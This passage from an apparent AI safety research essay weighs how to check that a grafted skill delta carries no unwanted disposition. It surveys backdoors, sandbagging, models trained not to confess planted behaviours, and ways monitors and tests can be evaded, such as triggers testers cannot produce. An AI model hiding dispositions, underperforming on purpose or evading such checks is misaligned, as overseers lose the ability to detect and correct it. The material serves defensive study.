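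Whether that last drop is desirable depends on what counts as the skill. For a company that wants a competent programmer, it removed a second unwanted behaviour. As a test of whether a model can keep what it learned from narrow training, the result is less encouraging, since about two thirds of the narrow behaviour disappeared along with the misalignment. Coherent code is also a low standard, because a readable program may still not work. Each condition had only one training run.

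Nadaf looked for the effect at the start of training. The first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational explanation. The difference was about 7% of the push the two updates shared. An inoculating prompt also weakened the push, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of that effect. But Nadaf did not follow the inoculated run to the end, and the early difference between insecure and educational code did not predict the final behaviour. The finished models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

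Another approach is to dilute the harmful examples by spreading them over more subjects. Nadaf kept the total amount of text fixed and found misaligned answers in 26.9% of cases with four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% with one, though the difference could be due to chance. Log-probabilities of misaligned answers rose more after joint training than after adding together four separately trained deltas, but the comparison reversed when Nadaf also took the aligned answers into account. These results give no reason to expect dilution to reduce misalignment, though they don't show that it increases it.

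### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation may leave the bad behaviour linked to the instruction that permitted it during training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three methods, which were inoculation, mixing harmful data with harmless data, and further training on harmless data. All three often eliminated misalignment on the standard questions, but the models could still become misaligned when a prompt contained cues resembling the harmful examples. For inoculated models, the triggers included system prompts that resembled the original instruction, harmless prompts, and even some prompts with the opposite meaning.

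The interventions usually reduced misalignment even when triggers were present, so they did more than hide it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore consider them potentially useful if developers know their limits. They also note that developers have already used inoculation prompting when post-training frontier models, and their own experiments were small and artificial by comparison.

Triggers that resemble ordinary work may be a danger for an operator. A model inoculated with the explanation that insecure code was part of a security exercise might behave well in most conversations but badly when a customer asks for help with a real security exercise. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations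 predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did, so the operator could use it to choose which customer prompts to test first.

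## How could anyone check that a graft carries only the skill?

A model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue, so passing them doesn't prove that a graft left the disposition behind. Researchers can test an extraction method properly by planting the disposition themselves, because they then know exactly what to look for, whereas the operator of a real drifted model doesn't.

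### An experiment with five arms

The researchers fine-tune a tested checkpoint on a mix of two datasets. One teaches a useful skill the model lacks, such as writing programs in an invented language. The other teaches an unrelated disposition, such as recommending a fictional airline whenever a user mentions travel. A separate team receives the original and fine-tuned checkpoints and extracts a candidate skill delta. This team knows about the skill but not the disposition, because an operator wouldn't know which disposition to leave out either.

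The researchers then give the same tests to five versions, or arms, of the starting checkpoint. The table uses invented scores to show what a clear success would look like.

| Added to the trusted copy | Skill score | Answers showing the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1% |
| Full delta | 80% | 60% |
| Candidate skill delta | 77% | 1% |
| Random delta of the same size | 5% | 1% |
| Skill delta trained on clean data | 79% | 1% |

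Tests on unrelated tasks would cover side effects, the remaining criterion for a successful graft. Testing the full delta shows whether the training produced both the skill and the disposition. If it didn't, the experiment can't show anything about separating them. The random delta shows how any change of that size affects the scores, although a delta from unrelated harmless training, scaled to the same size, would be a stricter control. The clean delta comes from training the same checkpoint on the skill data alone.

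The result supports separation if the candidate comes close to the full delta on skill and matches the clean delta on disposition. If the candidate scored 77% on skill and 55% on disposition, the extraction would have failed. Scores of 45% and 30% could mean partial separation, but scaling down the full delta could produce the same result. The researchers should therefore test the full delta at several strengths and check that the candidate shows less of the disposition at the same level of skill.

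The clean delta might also raise the disposition score, say to 15%. Learning the skill would then change the disposition even without the second dataset, and a candidate that also scored 15% would have left out everything the researchers planted. A single failed candidate is evidence only against the method that produced it. Researchers would have evidence that the skill and disposition are inseparable only if clean deltas kept changing the disposition across datasets and training methods.

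An experiment by Nadaf shows why the clean arm matters. Training on harmful advice about four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (units of log-probability). Training on the same amount of equally varied harmless text raised it by 115.2. Without the clean arm, nearly all of the increase would have seemed to come from the harmful advice. The models' written answers differed far more, with 26.9% misaligned after the harmful training and 1.0% after the harmless training.

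A disposition unrelated to the skill is also the easy case, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with examples that teach both together, such as working programs that exploit flaws in their tests. They should also try a disposition that appears only under a rare condition. The candidate could then score 1% on ordinary prompts and still carry the whole disposition. Unlike the researchers, an operator would not know which condition to test.

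### How much clean answers can prove

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this chance less than 5%. For large n, that leaves

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

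Nadaf's 2,100 clean answers after training without the persona subspace came from only 83 groups of prompts, so they aren't independent trials. If they were, the rate of misbehavior would be below about 0.14%. For each of three training runs, Nadaf collected 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and four to each of the others. Fifty answers to one question provide little information about another. The choice of questions matters a lot, because without the intervention the model misbehaved on 58 of the groups and not at all on the other 25.

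Nadaf therefore counts groups of prompts instead of answers. By that count, the clean result shows only that fewer than about 3.6% of prompt types provoke misalignment, and only if the 83 groups are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the usual eight questions but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

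Three clean training runs are also weak evidence that the training method is reliable. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few runs, but by the exact formula, the method could still fail in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence.

Ruling out a disposition that appears in one situation in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials, and a test with 2,100 trials would miss it about 98% of the time. If the model handles a million requests a day, the disposition would appear about ten times daily. The operator needs far fewer trials if she can guess which kind of request triggers it. If all of those situations fall within a category that makes up 1% of requests, testing only that category raises the rate to one in 1,000, and 3,000 trials are enough.

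Comparing two models takes more trials when the trusted copy also misbehaves occasionally. The operator would need about 7,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the misbehavior rate from 1% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Searching the weights for a hidden condition

A disposition that appears only under a rare condition is the hardest to find by sampling. But whatever produces it is always in the weights, so internal checks can find evidence of it without waiting for the condition to occur. Activation comparisons can find some of this evidence, though they work best after narrow training. The reconstitution test can help show whether an edit removed a known disposition or only suppressed it.

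Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the condition that sets off a hidden behavior. Khilar trained small models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. One model agreed with users' wrong answers when the input contained "Quartz ledger:". The method measures how strongly the weight delta in the early layers acts on each of the model's 49,152 tokens. It compares each score with scores from harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model, because fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens whatever the training data. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top-ranked token was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary cases, from two model families, the top token was part of the real trigger, and the method did not require running the suspect model.

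Khilar tested the method only on models with at most half a billion weights. Someone who knows the method can train a model to evade it. Because the method looks for particular words, it may miss a condition such as "the user works for a regulator", which people can express in many ways. False alarms depended on the training settings. The method flagged two of six harmless models when some of them had trained at a lower learning rate, but none after Khilar rescaled the deltas.

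The backdoor also doesn't depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An extracted skill delta could therefore leave out the revealing weights and still carry the backdoor.

An operator can also monitor the grafted copy while it is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. The method records the range of activations that normal inputs produce along these directions, then flags any input outside that range. In nine setups, it caught 93% to 100% of responses to a backdoor trigger the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. The operator learns of the disposition only when the trigger arrives, but she can still block the response. False alarms could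 be a problem when triggers are rare. If about ten of a million daily requests contained the trigger, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Several benchmarks measure how well auditors find a disposition without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. They used four training procedures for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many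 varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the models had been taught their behaviour and trained not to confess it. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that learned from documents describing their behaviour and received the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A drifted model is more likely to have learned from examples and its own attempts than from documents about itself, so the lower figures may be the better guide to how well the tools would work on one.

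In one of the planted behaviours, the target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. With a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession. The target model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a condition to test. The tool may also help find other behaviours with rare conditions, provided that the model reproduces the condition when it writes as the user.

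In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that a model with the adapter attached describes its own behaviour. They built on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), which showed the idea in two proof-of-concept settings. Agents using the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs. The next-best tool scored 53% in their comparison, but AuditBench's own figure of 58.0% would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

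Such success rates are hard to apply to a graft, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised for wrong guesses. It would also make ten guesses about a harmless graft. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often produces false reports of behaviours for models that have none like those in its training data. Claims that a model was hiding its abilities appeared in 33.0% of answers from two models that were doing so, but similar claims appeared in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that were not.

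In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for false alarms. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. It also taught models harmless habits as decoys, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers without training the models. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

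A grafted copy is like one of those decoys because its new skill makes it behave differently from the trusted copy, and an auditor could mistake any of the differences for a change in disposition. Taylor and colleagues did find a useful check for the skill score. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that was underperforming on purpose. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability.

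Auditors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they then miss more harmful models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents inspected the training data and questioned the model to decide whether the fine-tuning was harmful. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, a single agent caught 5.6% of harmful cases, and combining several audits of the same model raised this to 49.4%. Combining audits helped less when the researchers accepted false alarms on 5% of harmless models, raising the share caught from 40.4% to 55.8%. By the 3/n rule, the false alarm rate that "no false alarms" can rule out depends on how many harmless models the agents examined.

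### Testing for loyalty

In Forethought's essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose more ambitious tests for future AI systems that need new skills but must stay loyal to an institution. Other AI systems would test the altered copy by simulating situations it might face, especially crises and cases where it ought to report suspicious behaviour. They could begin with tests that need few resources and move to more intensive ones if they found cause for concern. Because software is easy to copy, they could also hold thousands of separate conversations with the same system, some lasting years in simulated time.

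If the testers could interpret the system's internal computations, they could check whether any of them served to detect a test. They might even change the system's internal representation of its situation from a test to real use, and then observe what it did.

The proposal assumes that the testers are usually at least as competent as the system they test, so they notice any clue that would reveal the test to that system. This assumption fails for a grafted skill, because the trusted copy that would test it lacks the skill. For stronger systems, the essay suggests keeping the difference in ability small and giving several testers more computing power to check each decision. An operator could likewise graft a large skill in small steps and test after each one.

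Some inputs are impossible for any tester to produce. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of a particular published number with hundreds of digits. The model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but the testers can't find the factors and so can't trigger the behaviour. Situations that take years to unfold present a similar problem because they take a lot of resources to simulate. Forethought's essay suggests either supervising the system whenever it meets an input that the testers could not have produced, or using internal checks. Supervision would work better for a years-long project than for the factors, because the supervisor would have more time to step in before the harm is done.

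### Is a weight change easier to verify than a whole model?

The main advantage of examining a delta is that subtraction removes everything the two models share. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitoring method on complete weights, without subtracting the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter was similarly better at describing recent changes. It described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers if the model had learned it after the adapter's training, but in only 8% to 10% if the base model already had it.

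An operator can also run the grafted and trusted copies on the same inputs and examine only the cases where they differ. She doesn't have to judge every answer, and she can search for inputs that make the difference as large as possible. A small delta also limits how much it can change the output of a single matrix:

‖ΔW · a‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖a‖

Here ΔW is the change to the matrix, a is the incoming activation vector and σ_max is the largest singular value of ΔW. Unlike a behavioural test, this limit covers every possible input, including those nobody can generate. But it becomes too loose to be useful in a deep network. If each later layer could double a disturbance, 30 layers could multiply it by about a billion.

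How easily an inspector can find a disposition also depends on how it got into the weights. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs certain networks' weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that this is much harder through fine-tuning, because an inspector could reconstruct from the weights any trigger that training can teach. If Kaneko is right, a disposition acquired through ordinary training should be easier to find than one an adversary built directly into the weights.

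The case against relying on the delta is that a small change can have large effects. Khilar cites an attack that planted a working backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by changing fewer than one weight in a million. A delta can also be small because the trusted copy already contains most of what the disposition needs. Nadaf could misalign an untouched model by adding a single direction to its activations, so a delta might only have to strengthen that direction. Inspecting the delta alone would not reveal this, because its effect depends on the weights around it, so the operator has to test the combined model.

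A delta is probably easier to check than a whole model if the trusted copy has been thoroughly tested and the delta comes from a short, well-documented training run. A delta from months of varied learning may be almost as hard to understand as the model itself. Checking the delta also doesn't correct flaws that earlier tests missed in the trusted copy.

Flaws that the checks miss can accumulate if each approved graft becomes part of the next trusted copy. If each graft has an independent 2% chance of carrying an unwanted disposition past the checks, the chance that at least one of 35 grafts does so is about 51%.
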